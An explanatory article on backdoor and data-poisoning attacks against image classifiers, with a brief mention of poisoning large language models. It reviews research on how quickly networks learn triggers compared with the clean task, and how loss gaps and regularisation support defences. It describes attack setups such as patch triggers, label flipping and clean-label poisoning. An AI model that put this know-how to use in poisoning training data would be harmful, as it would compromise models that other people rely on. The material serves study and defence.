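# Why neural networks learn backdoor triggers before the clean task

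## What is a backdoor, and what can "learned faster" mean?

A backdoor attack sabotages a machine-learning model through its training. In the usual version, the attacker adds a hidden pattern, the *trigger*, to a small share of the training examples and gives those examples a chosen label. The trained model works normally on ordinary inputs but returns the attacker's label whenever the trigger appears. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) built a backdoor into a classifier of American street signs. The classifier identified a stop sign with a yellow Post-it note on it as a speed limit sign, while its accuracy on unaltered signs fell by less than 1%.

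In many experiments with image classifiers, the model learns the trigger within the first few passes over the data, well before it can tell the ordinary images apart. Researchers usually describe this as the network learning the backdoor faster than the *clean task*, the ordinary classification problem. But "faster" has at least three meanings in their papers.

### How a classifier trains

A classifier takes an input, here an image, and returns a probability for each class on a fixed list. Its answer is the class with the highest probability. A neural network computes these probabilities in layers of simple arithmetic, using adjustable numbers called *parameters*. Training adjusts the parameters to make the network's answers agree with the labels in a training set.

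The *loss* measures how far the network's answers are from the labels. Most of the work on backdoors in image classifiers uses *cross-entropy*, which for a single example is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability that the network gives to the example's label. If the network gives ten classes equal probability, *p* is 0.1 and the loss is about 2.3. At *p* = 0.5 the loss is 0.69, and at *p* = 0.99 it is 0.01. Cross-entropy compares the answer with the label even when the label is wrong. If someone has labeled a picture of a frog "airplane", a low loss on that picture means that the network classifies it as an airplane. The *training loss* is the average loss over the training set, and a researcher who knows which examples carry the trigger can average over those separately.

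*Gradient descent* lowers the loss in small steps. Each step takes a random batch of examples, computes how the loss on the batch would change if each parameter moved slightly, and shifts all the parameters a little in the direction that reduces it. Examples the network gets wrong change the parameters more than examples it already gets right, as Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019) point out in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*. An *epoch* is one full pass through the training set. Turner and colleagues trained on 50,000 images in batches of 50, so each epoch took 1,000 steps and their run of 100,000 steps lasted 100 epochs.

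### A backdoor in CIFAR-10

Much of the evidence comes from CIFAR-10, a dataset of 32×32-pixel colour photographs in ten classes, such as airplane and truck. It has 50,000 training images (5,000 per class) and 10,000 test images.

Suppose an attacker picks 5,000 of the training images at random, stamps a small patch in the corner of each and labels them all "airplane". About 500 of them were already airplanes, so about 4,500 labels are now wrong. The training set now has about 9,500 images labeled "airplane", and slightly over half of them have the patch. Every image with the patch is labeled "airplane", so the patch predicts that label without exception in this training set. *Anti-Backdoor Learning* (Li, Koren and colleagues, 2021), the study behind most discussion of learning speed, used a similar setup.

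The 5,000 altered images are the *poisoned examples*, and their share of the training set, here 10%, is the *poisoning rate*. Airplane is the *target class*. Two numbers then describe the finished model. *Clean accuracy* is its accuracy on ordinary test images. The *attack success rate* is the share of test images that the model assigns to the target class once they carry the trigger. Turner and colleagues leave out the images that belong to the target class anyway:

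Pr[ *f*(*T*(*x*)) = *t* | *y* ≠ *t* ]

Here *f* is the model, *T* is the operation that adds the trigger, *x* is a test image, *y* is its true class and *t* is the target class. The count excludes images of the target class, which leaves 9,000 of CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images. If the target class is airplane and its 1,000 images were included, even a model with no backdoor would classify most of them correctly and so appear to have an attack success rate of nearly 10%.

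A successful attack has both a high attack success rate and high clean accuracy. With a patch of this kind, Li and colleagues measured an attack success rate of 100% and a clean accuracy of 85%, compared with 89% for the same network trained on clean data. Someone who checked only the clean accuracy would have little reason to suspect a backdoor.

### Dirty labels and clean labels

The airplane example is a *dirty-label* attack because it changes the labels of the poisoned examples. A *clean-label* attack leaves the labels correct and puts the trigger only on images that already belong to the target class, so nothing looks out of place to a person inspecting the data.

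Clean-label attacks are harder to carry out, and Barni, Kallas and Tondi (2019) explain why in *A new Backdoor Attack in CNNs by training set corruption*. If a frog is labelled "airplane", only the trigger distinguishes it from frogs labelled "frog", so the network has to rely on the trigger. If the picture shows an airplane, the network can learn the label from the wings and the sky instead. Turner and colleagues tried the naive version of a clean-label attack, adding a plain patch to correctly labelled images. Even with a quarter of a class poisoned, the attack success rate passed 50% for only one of the ten classes.

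Clean-label papers also tend to state the poisoning rate as a share of the target class rather than of the whole training set. In Turner and colleagues' experiments, "6%" means 300 images, or 0.6% of the training set. Li and colleagues list a rate of 10% for every attack they ran on CIFAR-10, including the clean-label ones. If that were a share of the whole training set, the clean-label attacks would have poisoned every image in the target class, airplane. Turner and colleagues found that a model trained on a fully poisoned class got the whole class wrong when the trigger was absent, which would limit clean accuracy to about 80% in Li and colleagues' setting. Li and colleagues report 83% and 84% for their two clean-label attacks, so they probably poisoned fewer images than that. Comparisons of speed between dirty-label and clean-label attacks therefore deserve some caution.

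### The attacks by name

Results in this field come attack by attack, and the same names recur:

- BadNets, after the paper by Gu and colleagues, uses a small fixed patch and changes the labels.
- Blend mixes a second image or pattern faintly into the whole picture and also changes the labels. It goes back to Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*.
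- SIG, the attack of Barni and colleagues, lays a faint wave pattern over images of the target class and leaves their labels alone.
- The label-consistent attack of Turner and colleagues (CL in some papers, LC in others) puts a patch on images of the target class that the attacker has first made hard to recognise. The labels stay correct.
- In the dynamic attack of Nguyen and Tran (2020), in *Input-Aware Dynamic Backdoor Attack*, the trigger differs from image to image, and one image's trigger does not work on another.
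- In a feature-space attack the trigger is a style or some other abstract property with no fixed pixel pattern. Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Feature Space Trojan Attack of Neural Networks by Controlled Detoxification*, gave pictures the look of a sunset.

*BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a large comparison of attacks and defences, also sorts attacks by what the attacker controls. Some attackers can only tamper with the data, while others run the training as well. Nguyen and Tran, like Cheng and colleagues, assumed an attacker who trains the model and hands it over finished. The victim never sees the training, so it doesn't help them to know which examples the model fitted first. Learning speed becomes useful when an honest party trains a model on data that somebody else has poisoned. Li and colleagues studied that situation. For the dynamic attack, they used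 Nguyen and Tran's ready-made trigger generator to poison a training set, then trained a network on it in the ordinary way.

### Three meanings of "faster"

For Li and colleagues, a backdoor is learned faster if the average training loss on the poisoned examples gets close to zero in fewer epochs than the average on the clean ones. They train one network on the poisoned training set and plot both averages at each epoch. The difference between the two at a given epoch is the *loss gap*. Wu and colleagues use "faster" in the same way, and they report that the poisoned loss falls faster in most cases but not all.

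Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Learning Curves*, also write of how fast a model learns a backdoor, but their horizontal axis is not time. They multiply the loss on the poisoned data by a weight β between 0 and 1 and look for the parameters *w* that minimise the total:

*L*(clean data, *w*) + β · *L*(poisoned data, *w*) + λ · Ω(*w*)

The last term, the *regularisation*, penalises complicated solutions, and λ sets how heavily. At β = 0 the poisoned data has no influence, and at β = 1 it counts in full. Each value of β has its own best *w*, and for each one Cinà and colleagues record the loss on test images with the trigger. A backdoor is fast in their sense if the best *w* already gives a low loss on these images when β is small and the poisoned data has little weight.

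The two measures can disagree. A network might fit a trigger only after fifty epochs but then fit it completely, even with the poisoned data at a tenth of its normal weight. Li and colleagues would call this slow learning, and Cinà and colleagues would call it fast. Li and colleagues compare poisoned with clean examples within one training run, whereas Cinà and colleagues mostly compare backdoored classifiers that differ in, say, regularisation strength or trigger size. The results from Cinà and colleagues therefore bear on what makes a model vulnerable, and only indirectly on whether it learns the trigger before the clean task.

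In the third sense, a model learns a pattern quickly if it needs few examples of it. Chen and colleagues achieved an attack success rate above 90% in face recognition with about 50 poisoned examples among some 600,000, and Turner and colleagues found that 75 images, 0.15% of the training set, were enough for a BadNets attack on CIFAR-10. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) examines the same question for large language models, which generate text. Such results usually come from the finished model, so they don't show when during training the backdoor formed.

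Counting examples also differs from counting training steps. In the language-model experiments, the model needed more poisoned examples to reach a given attack success rate when they were packed more densely into each batch. The paper suggests this is because success depends mainly on the number of poisoned examples but also on how many successive gradient steps include some.

### Why the order of learning matters

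A company that trains on outside data usually does not know whether any of it is poisoned, how much is, or what the trigger is. One way to look for poison is to use a classifier that has never seen it. Turner and colleagues trained one on 1,024 trusted images and ran it over a training set in which 100 of the 50,000 images were poisoned with wrong labels. As expected for mislabelled images, the poisoned ones tended to have a high loss, and about 20 of them were among the 300 images with the highest loss. A random 300 would contain fewer than one on average. But the method needs trusted data, and it relies on the labels being wrong, whereas in a clean-label attack they are correct.

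A difference in learning speed would offer another way to find poisoned images, without any trusted data. If the network fits the trigger first during training on the poisoned set, the poisoned images will have unusually low loss, rather than high loss, in the early epochs. Whoever runs the training can see this and act before the model is finished. Li and colleagues built their defence, *anti-backdoor learning*, on this idea. They also argue that attackers cannot easily escape it, because a trigger that is hard to learn makes the attack weak or means it needs many more poisoned examples.

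*Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation* (2025) lists three later defences, from 2023 to 2025, that refine this approach. *Two Sides of the Same Coin* (2026) still assumes that poisoned examples are generally easier to learn, but notes that some clean examples have about as low a loss after training. A defender who wants to use the gap in loss therefore has to measure it early in training or widen it.

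## What do the training curves of poisoned and clean examples look like?

Li and colleagues made nine poisoned versions of CIFAR-10, each with a different attack and a poisoning rate of 10%. They trained a new WideResNet-16-1, a small image classifier with 16 layers, on each version for 100 epochs. At each epoch, they recorded the average loss on the poisoned examples and on the clean examples.

They also left out data augmentation, the common practice of randomly cropping, flipping or partly masking the training images, because it weakens backdoors. A corner patch therefore stayed whole and in the same place at every epoch, which makes a trigger easy to learn.

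In all nine attacks, the loss on the poisoned examples fell much faster in the first few epochs than the loss on the clean ones, which fell more steadily and over a longer period. In six of the attacks, the poisoned loss was almost zero after two epochs. It fell more slowly in the other three: SIG and two feature-space attacks, FC (feature collision) and LBA (the latent backdoor attack).

| Attack | Trigger | Attack success rate | Poisoned loss near zero after two epochs? |
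|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | Small patch | 100% | Yes |
| Trojan | Fixed watermark-like pattern | 100% | Yes |
| Blend | Faint overlay of random pixels | 100% | Yes |
| Dynamic | Differs from image to image | 100% | Yes |
| Label-consistent (CL) | Patch on hard-to-recognise images of the target class | 99.83% | Yes |
| DFST (Cheng and colleagues) | Change of visual style | 99.76% | Yes |
| SIG | Faint wave on images of the target class | 99.46% | No |
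| LBA | Pattern found by optimisation | 99.13% | No |
| FC | Pattern found by optimisation | 88.52% | No |

### Stronger attacks and higher poisoning rates

Li and colleagues conclude that the poisoned loss falls faster for stronger attacks. The three slow attacks have the three lowest success rates, but most of the differences are tiny. SIG's success rate is 0.3 percentage points below DFST's, or about 27 of the 9,000 test images counted. Only FC is clearly weaker than the rest, so this comparison only weakly supports a general rule.

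Wu and colleagues provide better evidence, because they varied the trigger's strength within the same attack. They changed the opacity of the overlay in Blend and the height of the wave in SIG, with the poisoning rate fixed at 10%. The stronger the trigger, the faster the poisoned loss fell. They used a different network, PreAct-ResNet18, and did augment the data, so the pattern does not depend on Li and colleagues' favourable conditions. The exception was BadNets, whose poisoned loss sometimes fell more slowly than the clean loss.

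The poisoning rate also affects how fast the loss on poisoned examples falls. Li and colleagues trained on BadNets data with rates of 1%, 5% and 10%, and this loss fell faster at each higher rate. Wu and colleagues found the same trend. But BadNets had a success rate of 99.5% even at a poisoning rate of 1%, so an attack that takes longer to learn can still end up almost as strong.

Part of this effect comes from the number of poisoned images per epoch, which is 5,000 at a poisoning rate of 10% and 500 at 1%. A slower curve at 1% therefore doesn't show that the network learned less from each poisoned image. Epochs are still the right unit for comparing when the network learns the trigger and the clean task, because the number of clean images per epoch hardly changes. When fewer images contain the trigger, the network has more time to learn the clean task while it is still learning the trigger.

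Li and colleagues also plotted both losses on two other datasets. GTSRB has about 39,000 pictures of German traffic signs in 43 classes. The other is a 12-class subset of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, with about 12,400 images at a much higher resolution than CIFAR-10's. Li and colleagues offer these curves as further evidence of the pattern, but on these datasets they tested only BadNets, Trojan and Blend, which all had success rates of 99.8% or more, and not the slower attacks.

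### What an average can hide

Li and colleagues point out that their curves are averages and that some poisoned examples can still have a high loss when the average is low. Suppose the average loss over 5,000 poisoned images is 0.05. Every image might have a loss of 0.05, so the network would give the target class a probability of about 95% for each one. Alternatively, 4,950 images might have a loss of almost zero and the other 50 a loss of 5, which means a probability below 1%. A defender who removed all the low-loss images would catch every poisoned image in the first case but miss 50 in the second. According to Li and colleagues, the Trojan and Dynamic attacks can succeed with as few as 50 or 100 poisoned images.

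The average clean loss also hides variation. An average of 0.5 could mean that three quarters of the clean images have a loss near zero and the rest have a loss of about 2. Many clean images would then be fitted as well as the poisoned ones, even though the two averages were far apart.

A measurement by Li and colleagues suggests how much the losses of poisoned and clean examples overlap later in training. They trained in the ordinary way on data with 10% BadNets poison and, after epoch 20, selected the 1% of images with the lowest loss. Of these, 26% were poisoned on CIFAR-10, 21% on the ImageNet subset and 89% on GTSRB, compared with the 10% expected from a random selection. Low loss was therefore a poor sign of poison by epoch 20 on two of the three datasets, although the average poisoned loss on CIFAR-10 had been close to zero since epoch 2.

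### An uneven comparison

The two curves also cover very different sets of examples. The poisoned images share one label and, in most of these attacks, one trigger, so a single rule covers them all. The clean images come from ten classes and include unusual and ambiguous pictures. As Li and colleagues say, no typical dataset consists only of easy examples, and the hard ones take time to learn. The gap between the curves therefore shows that the trigger is easier to learn than the clean task as a whole, but not that it is easier than every part of that task.

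Some of the gap would appear even if the network ignored the trigger. In the dirty-label example from the previous section, 19% of the training images have the label "airplane" and 9% have each of the other labels. A network that had learned only these frequencies would give "airplane" a probability of 0.19 for every image. Its average loss would be 1.66 on the poisoned images and about 2.33 on the clean ones, a gap of 0.67. But class frequencies can't bring the poisoned loss near zero, so they explain only a small early gap and not the curves that Li and colleagues found.

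Giving all the poisoned examples the same label has a larger effect than this. *Enhancing All-to-X Backdoor Attacks with Optimized Target Class Mapping* (2025) compares attacks that divide the poisoned examples among different numbers of target classes. The loss on poisoned examples falls rapidly early in training only when they all have the same target class.

SIG is a clean-label attack, so its poisoned images are correctly labelled airplanes, and part of the fall in their loss is probably ordinary learning of the target class. One could measure how much by tracking the loss on the same images without the wave, or at least on other clean airplanes. Li and colleagues' clean curve can't serve as that control because it averages over all ten classes.

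This problem affects the label-consistent attack less, since its airplanes are hard to recognise. Its poisoned loss still reached zero sooner than SIG's, which suggests the network was relying on the patch. But the loss may also have fallen sooner because a patch is easier to learn than SIG's faint wave.

Results at a lower poisoning rate suggest that correct labels weaken the link to the trigger. At 1%, Li and colleagues measured success rates of 62% for SIG and 54% for the label-consistent attack, compared with 97% or more for BadNets, Trojan, Blend and Dynamic.

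### From training loss to attack success

A low loss on the poisoned training examples doesn't guarantee a working backdoor. If every training image carried the trigger and the label "airplane", a network that predicted "airplane" for every input would have almost zero loss. It would have no backdoor, because the trigger wouldn't change its predictions.

In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found that something similar can happen in practice. When they fine-tuned models on a small set of poisoned examples, some failed to learn a backdoor. The models learned it reliably when the same examples were mixed with clean ones of the same task and format. The effect appeared in language models and in an image classifier. They argue that poisoned examples alone are ambiguous, and that clean ones let the model identify the trigger as the feature that goes with the attacker's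 answer. In Li and colleagues' experiments, 45,000 clean images resolve this ambiguity from the start.

An attack can also succeed while the loss is well above zero, because it only needs to make the target class the most probable one. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Orthogonality and Linearity of Backdoor Attacks*, trained networks to be less confident about poisoned images. With a patch trigger and their lowest confidence setting, the finished network gave the target class a probability of about 0.68 (a loss of 0.39), and the attack success rate was still 100%.

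To know when a backdoor starts to work, then, one has to measure the attack success rate itself during training. Zhang and colleagues did this for 13 attacks on CIFAR-10, using a network called ResNet-18:

| | Epoch 10 | Epoch 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate, lowest to highest | 93% to 100% | 94% to 100% |
| Clean accuracy, lowest to highest | 68% to 82% | 90% to 94% |

These figures come from test images, so they show that the networks had learned to respond to the trigger in general and had not just memorised the poisoned training images. They also cover attacks that Li and colleagues did not test, such as WaNet, which slightly warps the whole image. Some of the attacks, including WaNet, were designed for an attacker who controls the training. Zhang and colleagues followed each attack's original implementation, so the results for those attacks are weaker evidence of what happens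 when an honest party trains on poisoned data.

Zhang and colleagues describe backdoor learning as a two-stage process in which the network learns the backdoor within a few epochs and then gradually learns the clean task. Their figures support the claim that the network finishes learning the backdoor early, but not a sharp division between the stages. With BadNets, clean accuracy was already 71% at epoch 10 and eventually reached 94%. A network they trained on clean data alone had reached 78% by epoch 10. The backdoored network had therefore learned most of the clean task by the end of the supposed backdoor stage, but these two measurements don't show how much it had learned when the trigger first began to work.

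They also separated the stages by hand, training a network on a BadNets-poisoned dataset for ten epochs and then on only clean images for another 100. The attack success rate was 100% after each stage, while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 91%. The 73% accuracy after ten epochs means that the first stage evidently included clean learning as well, but the experiment does show that the backdoor survived 100 epochs of training without poisoned examples.

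### Why an early backdoor persists

Zhang and colleagues' theory is mainly about this persistence. It takes the early learning of the backdoor as an assumption and asks why later training on clean images doesn't erase it. Let θ_b be the network's parameters once it has learned the backdoor and θ_c its parameters once it has also learned the clean task. For a triggered image *x*, they approximate the network's output *f* as

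*f*(*x*, θ_c) ≈ *f*(*x*, θ_b) + ∇*f*(*x*, θ_b) · (θ_c − θ_b)

The gradient ∇*f* is the direction of parameter change that affects the output on *x* most. If clean training moves the parameters at a right angle to that direction, the last term is zero and the network still outputs the target class. Zhang and colleagues call this property *orthogonality*.

To test this, they measured the angle between the average loss gradient of 1,024 clean images and that of 1,024 poisoned images. With BadNets the angle was 72° at epoch 10 and 79° at epoch 100, and with Blend it rose from 61° to 73°. Following earlier work, they count about 70° as orthogonal. That is a loose standard. The cosine of 70° is 0.34, so a small step along the clean gradient would still lower the poisoned loss about a third as much as an equally long step along the poisoned gradient. At such angles clean training slightly reinforces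 the backdoor, which would also help it persist.

Their other property, *linearity*, concerns the neurons that respond most to poisoned images. Zhang and colleagues added random noise to the inputs of this part of the network and tested how well a straight-line relationship predicted the change in its outputs. On a scale where 1 is a perfect fit, BadNets scored 0.99 at both epoch 10 and epoch 100. SIG scored 0.73 and then 0.77, and a network without a backdoor scored below 0.5.

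A network can evidently learn a backdoor within ten epochs without much orthogonality or linearity. The composite attack, whose trigger is a combination of ordinary features from the dataset, had an angle of only 40° and a linearity of 0.72 at epoch 10, yet its success rate was already 93%, one percentage point below its final value. This result counts against a link between these properties and speed, although SIG was also one of the slow attacks in Li and colleagues' experiments.

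### What the network retains of a poisoned image

A loss curve shows when the network starts giving the right label, but not what it uses to do so. In *Exploring Dynamic Properties of Backdoor Training Through Information Bottleneck*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) looked inside the network during training under six attacks, including BadNets, Blend, WaNet and the label-consistent attack, mostly on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18. They separated poisoned images, clean images of the target class and clean images of other classes, which allows a closer comparison than averaging over all the clean data.

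Their measure was *mutual information*, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. For an image *X* and the output *T* of the network's last hidden layer, just before it computes the class probabilities, the formula is

*I*(*X*; *T*) = Σ *p*(*x*, *t*) ln [ *p*(*x*, *t*) / ( *p*(*x*) *p*(*t*) ) ]

The value is high if the last layer responds differently to each image, because *T* then contains a lot of information about *X*. It is close to zero if the layer responds to a whole group of images in the same way.

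In an ordinary network, this mutual information doesn't change during training, because even tiny differences between outputs are enough to identify each image. Liu and colleagues therefore added random noise inside the network, so that only larger differences counted, and used a second network to estimate the mutual information. To check the estimator, they used it to measure how much information an image gives about whether it carries the trigger, which can be at most 0.325. The estimate was 0.321. Halving the noise raised the values but didn't change the overall patterns.

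They divide training into four phases:

1. In early learning, the network rapidly takes in information about the images, and it picks up simple triggers.
2. In the transition, *I*(*X*; *T*) reaches its peak.
3. In compression, the network discards details that it doesn't need for the label, and the value falls.
4. In final convergence, the values settle.

BadNets and Blend look alike in Li and colleagues' account of the loss but differ greatly here. With BadNets, *I*(*X*; *T*) stayed higher for the poisoned images than for the clean classes, even after compression. In two-dimensional maps of the last layer's output, the poisoned images quickly formed a separate cluster, which later split into smaller ones. With Blend, the poisoned images formed a compact cluster and *I*(*X*; *T*) fell almost to zero, which means the network had learned to treat all images with the overlay nearly alike, whatever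 they originally showed.

Liu and colleagues attribute the high value for BadNets to the network storing both the patch and the original picture. But the patch can't directly account for it, because mutual information within this group depends only on differences between images, and the patch is the same in every poisoned image. A likelier reason is that the poisoned images come from all ten classes and the network still partly distinguishes their contents, which fits with the smaller clusters in the maps.

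With WaNet, by contrast, the poisoned images were mixed in with the clean ones early in training and had similar mutual information. They separated only in the later phases. The account of the label-consistent attack is harder to follow. In one analysis, the network discards the content of the poisoned images and relies on the patch, which lowers *I*(*X*; *T*). In another, the same images merge into the target class's cluster, which supposedly raises *I*(*X*; *T*).

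Liu and colleagues took measurements only at selected epochs, so their curves show when the network learns a trigger less precisely than a loss computed at every epoch would. When they cut the poisoning rate from 10% to 1%, *I*(*X*; *T*) for the poisoned images fell rapidly to almost zero for both WaNet and Blend. How much of the original image the network retains thus depends on both the poisoning rate and the type of trigger.

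## What do the backdoor learning curves of Cinà et al. measure?

A backdoor learning curve plots loss on triggered test images against β, the weight of the poisoned data in the training objective, rather than against training time. For each β, Cinà and colleagues measure the best classifier's loss, treating the attacker's label as correct. At β = 0, that classifier has already learned the clean task without being trained on the trigger, so the curve can't show which of the two a network would learn first.

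Cinà and colleagues illustrate the idea with points in a plane and a classifier that can separate them with curved boundaries. With strong regularisation (λ = 10), the loss on triggered points is low only near β = 1, where a poisoned point counts as much as a clean one. With weaker regularisation (λ = 1), the loss is already low at a small β.

### The slope at β = 0

To put a number on how fast a classifier learns the backdoor, Cinà and colleagues use the steepness of the curve at its left end. Call the whole training objective *J*: the clean loss, plus β times the poisoned loss, plus λ times the regularisation term Ω. Let *w*\* be the parameters that minimise *J* for a given β. At a minimum the gradient is zero:

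∇*L*(clean, *w*\*) + β · ∇*L*(poisoned, *w*\*) + λ · ∇Ω(*w*\*) = 0

This holds for every β, so when β increases, *w*\* must shift to keep the sum at zero. Differentiating the equation with respect to β gives

∇*L*(poisoned, *w*\*) + *H* · d*w*\*/dβ = 0

Here *H* is the *Hessian*, the matrix of second derivatives of *J*, which describes how sharply the objective curves in each direction. Solving for the shift in the parameters gives

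d*w*\*/dβ = −*H*⁻¹ ∇*L*(poisoned, *w*\*)

The chain rule then turns this shift into a change in the loss on triggered test images:

d*L*(triggered test)/dβ = −∇*L*(triggered test, *w*\*) · *H*⁻¹ · ∇*L*(poisoned, *w*\*)

Koh and Liang (2017) used the same expression for single examples in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*. An *influence function* estimates, without retraining the model, how the loss on one test example would change if one training example counted slightly more. Cinà and colleagues' slope is, apart from a scale factor, the sum of these influences over all pairs of a poisoned training image and a triggered test image.

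Koh and Liang name two properties that make a training example influential: a high loss, and a gradient that points in a direction where the rest of the data varies little. The second matters because moving the parameters in that direction hardly raises the loss on other examples. Dirty-label poisoned examples usually have both properties at β = 0, because the clean classifier gets them wrong and ordinary images contain little that resembles the trigger.

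The raw slope can be any number, so Cinà and colleagues rescale it to lie between −1 and 1:

θ = −(2/π) · arctan( d*L*/dβ at β = 0 )

The minus sign makes θ positive when the loss falls. A value near zero means a little poison has almost no effect. A raw slope of −1 gives θ = 0.5, a slope of −10 gives 0.94 and a slope of −100 gives 0.994. Small differences between values close to 1 can therefore correspond to large differences in steepness.

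### A worked case: a patch in a black corner

One case simple enough to work out by hand is a linear classifier that separates 7s from 1s in MNIST, a dataset of small greyscale images of handwritten digits. The classifier multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds up the results. The corners of the clean images are black, so their pixel values are zero and the clean images don't constrain the weights there. Only the regularisation resists changes to those weights. If Ω is ½‖*w*‖², the regularisation term has curvature λ.

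Now suppose that *m* images of a 7 have the same patch *t* in the corner and the label "1". The patch's contribution to the slope is proportional to

*m* · ‖*t*‖² / λ

where ‖*t*‖² is the sum of the squared pixel values in the patch. The constant of proportionality depends on how badly the clean classifier gets these images wrong.

Cinà and colleagues examine three factors that all appear in this formula: the share of poisoned examples, the size or visibility of the trigger, and the complexity of the model, which they control mainly through λ. The effect of the share of poisoned examples follows almost by definition. Because the objective adds up the loss over all poisoned examples, doubling their number while halving the weight of each leaves their total effect about the same.

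### Experiments with linear and kernel classifiers

Most of the experiments use *convex* classifiers, whose training objective has a single valley, so training can't get stuck in a poor solution. Three have a straight boundary between the classes: logistic regression, the ridge classifier and the linear support vector machine (SVM). The fourth, an SVM with a radial basis function (RBF) kernel, can have a curved boundary, and its extra setting γ controls how sharply that boundary can bend.

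Each problem had two classes, with 1,500 training images and 500 test images. The main pairs were 7 and 1 from MNIST, airplane and frog from CIFAR-10, and tench (a fish) and truck from Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. On MNIST the classifiers worked directly on the pixels. For the other two datasets, Cinà and colleagues ran the images through a pretrained AlexNet network and gave its output to the classifiers.

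The trigger was a random patch in the lower right corner, 3×3 pixels on MNIST and 8×8 on CIFAR-10. On Imagenette it was a faint pattern over the image. Poisoned images received the label of the other class, so a 7 with the trigger was labeled "1" and vice versa. Each class had its own trigger. A linear classifier can't use one patch for both swaps, because a patch always shifts the score in the same direction.

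The curves became steeper with weaker regularisation, a larger share of poisoned training data (1%, 10% and 20%) and a stronger trigger. To strengthen the trigger, Cinà and colleagues doubled the patch's width and height or made the Imagenette pattern more visible. A flexible classifier learned the backdoor quickly even from a small share of poison, and a larger trigger had the most effect when regularisation was weak. In flexible classifiers, the loss on clean test images stayed almost constant, so learning the backdoor did not harm performance on the clean task.

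However, a curve's steepness partly depends on where it starts. For logistic regression on MNIST, the plotted losses reach about 15 with weak regularisation (λ = 0.01) but only about 5 with strong regularisation (λ = 10). Weak regularisation permits large weights, which make the classifier very confident that a triggered 7 is still a 7, so the loss for the attacker's label is very high. That loss can fall a long way before the classifier's prediction changes. The attack success rate avoids this problem because it depends only on which labels the classifier predicts.

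### High clean accuracy with a weak backdoor

The success rates confirm that regularisation matters. In a 2021 workshop version of the study, Cinà and colleagues give them for a strongly and a weakly regularised version of each linear classifier, with 10% of the training data poisoned:

| Data | Classifier | Strong regularisation | Weak regularisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 7 and 1 | Logistic regression | 28% (λ = 10) | 96% (λ = 0.01) |
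| MNIST, 7 and 1 | Linear SVM | 19% (λ = 100) | 96% (λ = 0.1) |
| MNIST, 7 and 1 | Ridge | 3% (λ = 1,000) | 100% (λ = 1) |
| CIFAR-10, airplane and frog | Logistic regression | 42% (λ = 1,000) | 93% (λ = 0.1) |
| CIFAR-10, airplane and frog | Linear SVM | 32% (λ = 10,000) | 92% (λ = 0.1) |
| CIFAR-10, airplane and frog | Ridge | 27% (λ = 10,000) | 95% (λ = 100) |

Clean accuracy was above 90% in every setting they tried except one, an RBF classifier that reached only 75%. So in a range of settings, a classifier does the clean task well but is largely unaffected by the trigger.

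The text is inconsistent about where this range lies. For linear classifiers, the 2024 journal version places it among "low-regularized classifiers". The workshop version recommends a small λ but describes the resulting classifier as strongly regularised, although a small λ means weak regularisation. The success rates in the table show that the backdoor is weak when λ is large, so the range lies there. The journal version's conclusions agree, and so does the poster by Cinà and colleagues, which recommends a small *C*. Since *C* is 1/λ, the mistake may have come from switching between *C* and λ. For the RBF classifier, the best settings combine a large λ with a small γ.

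How well regularisation works depends on the data. When clean accuracy is above 90%, the model misclassifies fewer than 10% of ordinary test images, so the ridge classifier's 3% on MNIST is no more than one might expect without a backdoor. The 27% to 42% on CIFAR-10 is well above that level, so strong regularisation weakened the backdoor there but did not remove it. Larger or more visible triggers also narrowed the range of safe settings.

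Cinà and colleagues advise choosing the strongest regularisation that still gives acceptable clean accuracy, which a defender can do without knowing the trigger. But calculating θ requires poisoned training examples and triggered test images, so a defender who has neither would have to invent a trigger and hope the real one behaves similarly.

### How the weights change

Two further measures track the parameters of a convex classifier as β rises. If *w*₀ is the parameter vector at β = 0 and *w*_β the vector at a higher β, then

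ρ = ‖*w*_β‖

ν = ½ · ( 1 − *w*₀ · *w*_β / (‖*w*₀‖ ‖*w*_β‖) )

The first is the length of the new vector, which Cinà and colleagues treat as a measure of complexity. The second measures how far the vector has turned. It is 0 if the direction has not changed, 0.5 at a right angle and 1 if the direction has reversed.

In the linear classifiers, ρ generally grew as they learned the backdoor. Their boundary stays straight whatever the weights are, so "more complex" here means that the weights are larger and the score changes more when the input changes. For logistic regression on MNIST, ν reached roughly 0.3, an angle of about 66°. Maps of a linear SVM's weights on MNIST show that some of the change was in the lower right corner, where the weights under the patch became large.

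A flexible RBF classifier, with a small λ and a large γ, learned the backdoor with little growth in ρ. With a small γ, it behaved like a linear classifier, and ρ grew. Cinà and colleagues report one exception to the general pattern, the MNIST pair 5 and 2. The clean classifier for these digits was already complex, and adding the backdoor did not increase its complexity.

Cinà et al. also used influence functions to find the seven training images that mattered most for one randomly chosen test image on each dataset. Many of the seven contained the trigger in weakly regularised classifiers, but not in strongly regularised ones. This is only an illustration because it uses so few test images, but it fits the success rates.

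### Fine-tuned neural networks

The journal version adds two pretrained deep networks, ResNet-18 and the larger ResNet-50, which Cinà and colleagues fine-tuned on all ten classes of Imagenette. They treated training for 50 epochs instead of ten, or using the larger network, as greater complexity.

| Network and training time | Attack success, 5% poison | Attack success, 15% poison | Clean accuracy |
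|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, 10 epochs | 42% | 88% | 96% |
| ResNet-18, 50 epochs | 53% | 89% | 97% |
| ResNet-50, 10 epochs | 72% | 94% | 98% |
| ResNet-50, 50 epochs | 81% | 95% | 99% |

At a poisoning rate of 5%, using the larger network made much more difference than training for longer. At 15%, neither made much difference. Neither comparison isolates the effect of complexity, because extra epochs also give a network more time to fit the poisoned examples, and ResNet-50 was also better at the clean task.

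For these networks Cinà and colleagues did not use the formula with the Hessian. They estimated the slope from the loss at β = 0 and at a second value *h*:

d*L*/dβ ≈ [ *L*(β = *h*) − *L*(β = 0) ] / *h*

They then rescaled the result to θ as before. Undoing the arctan recovers the fall in the loss:

fall in loss = *h* · tan(πθ/2)

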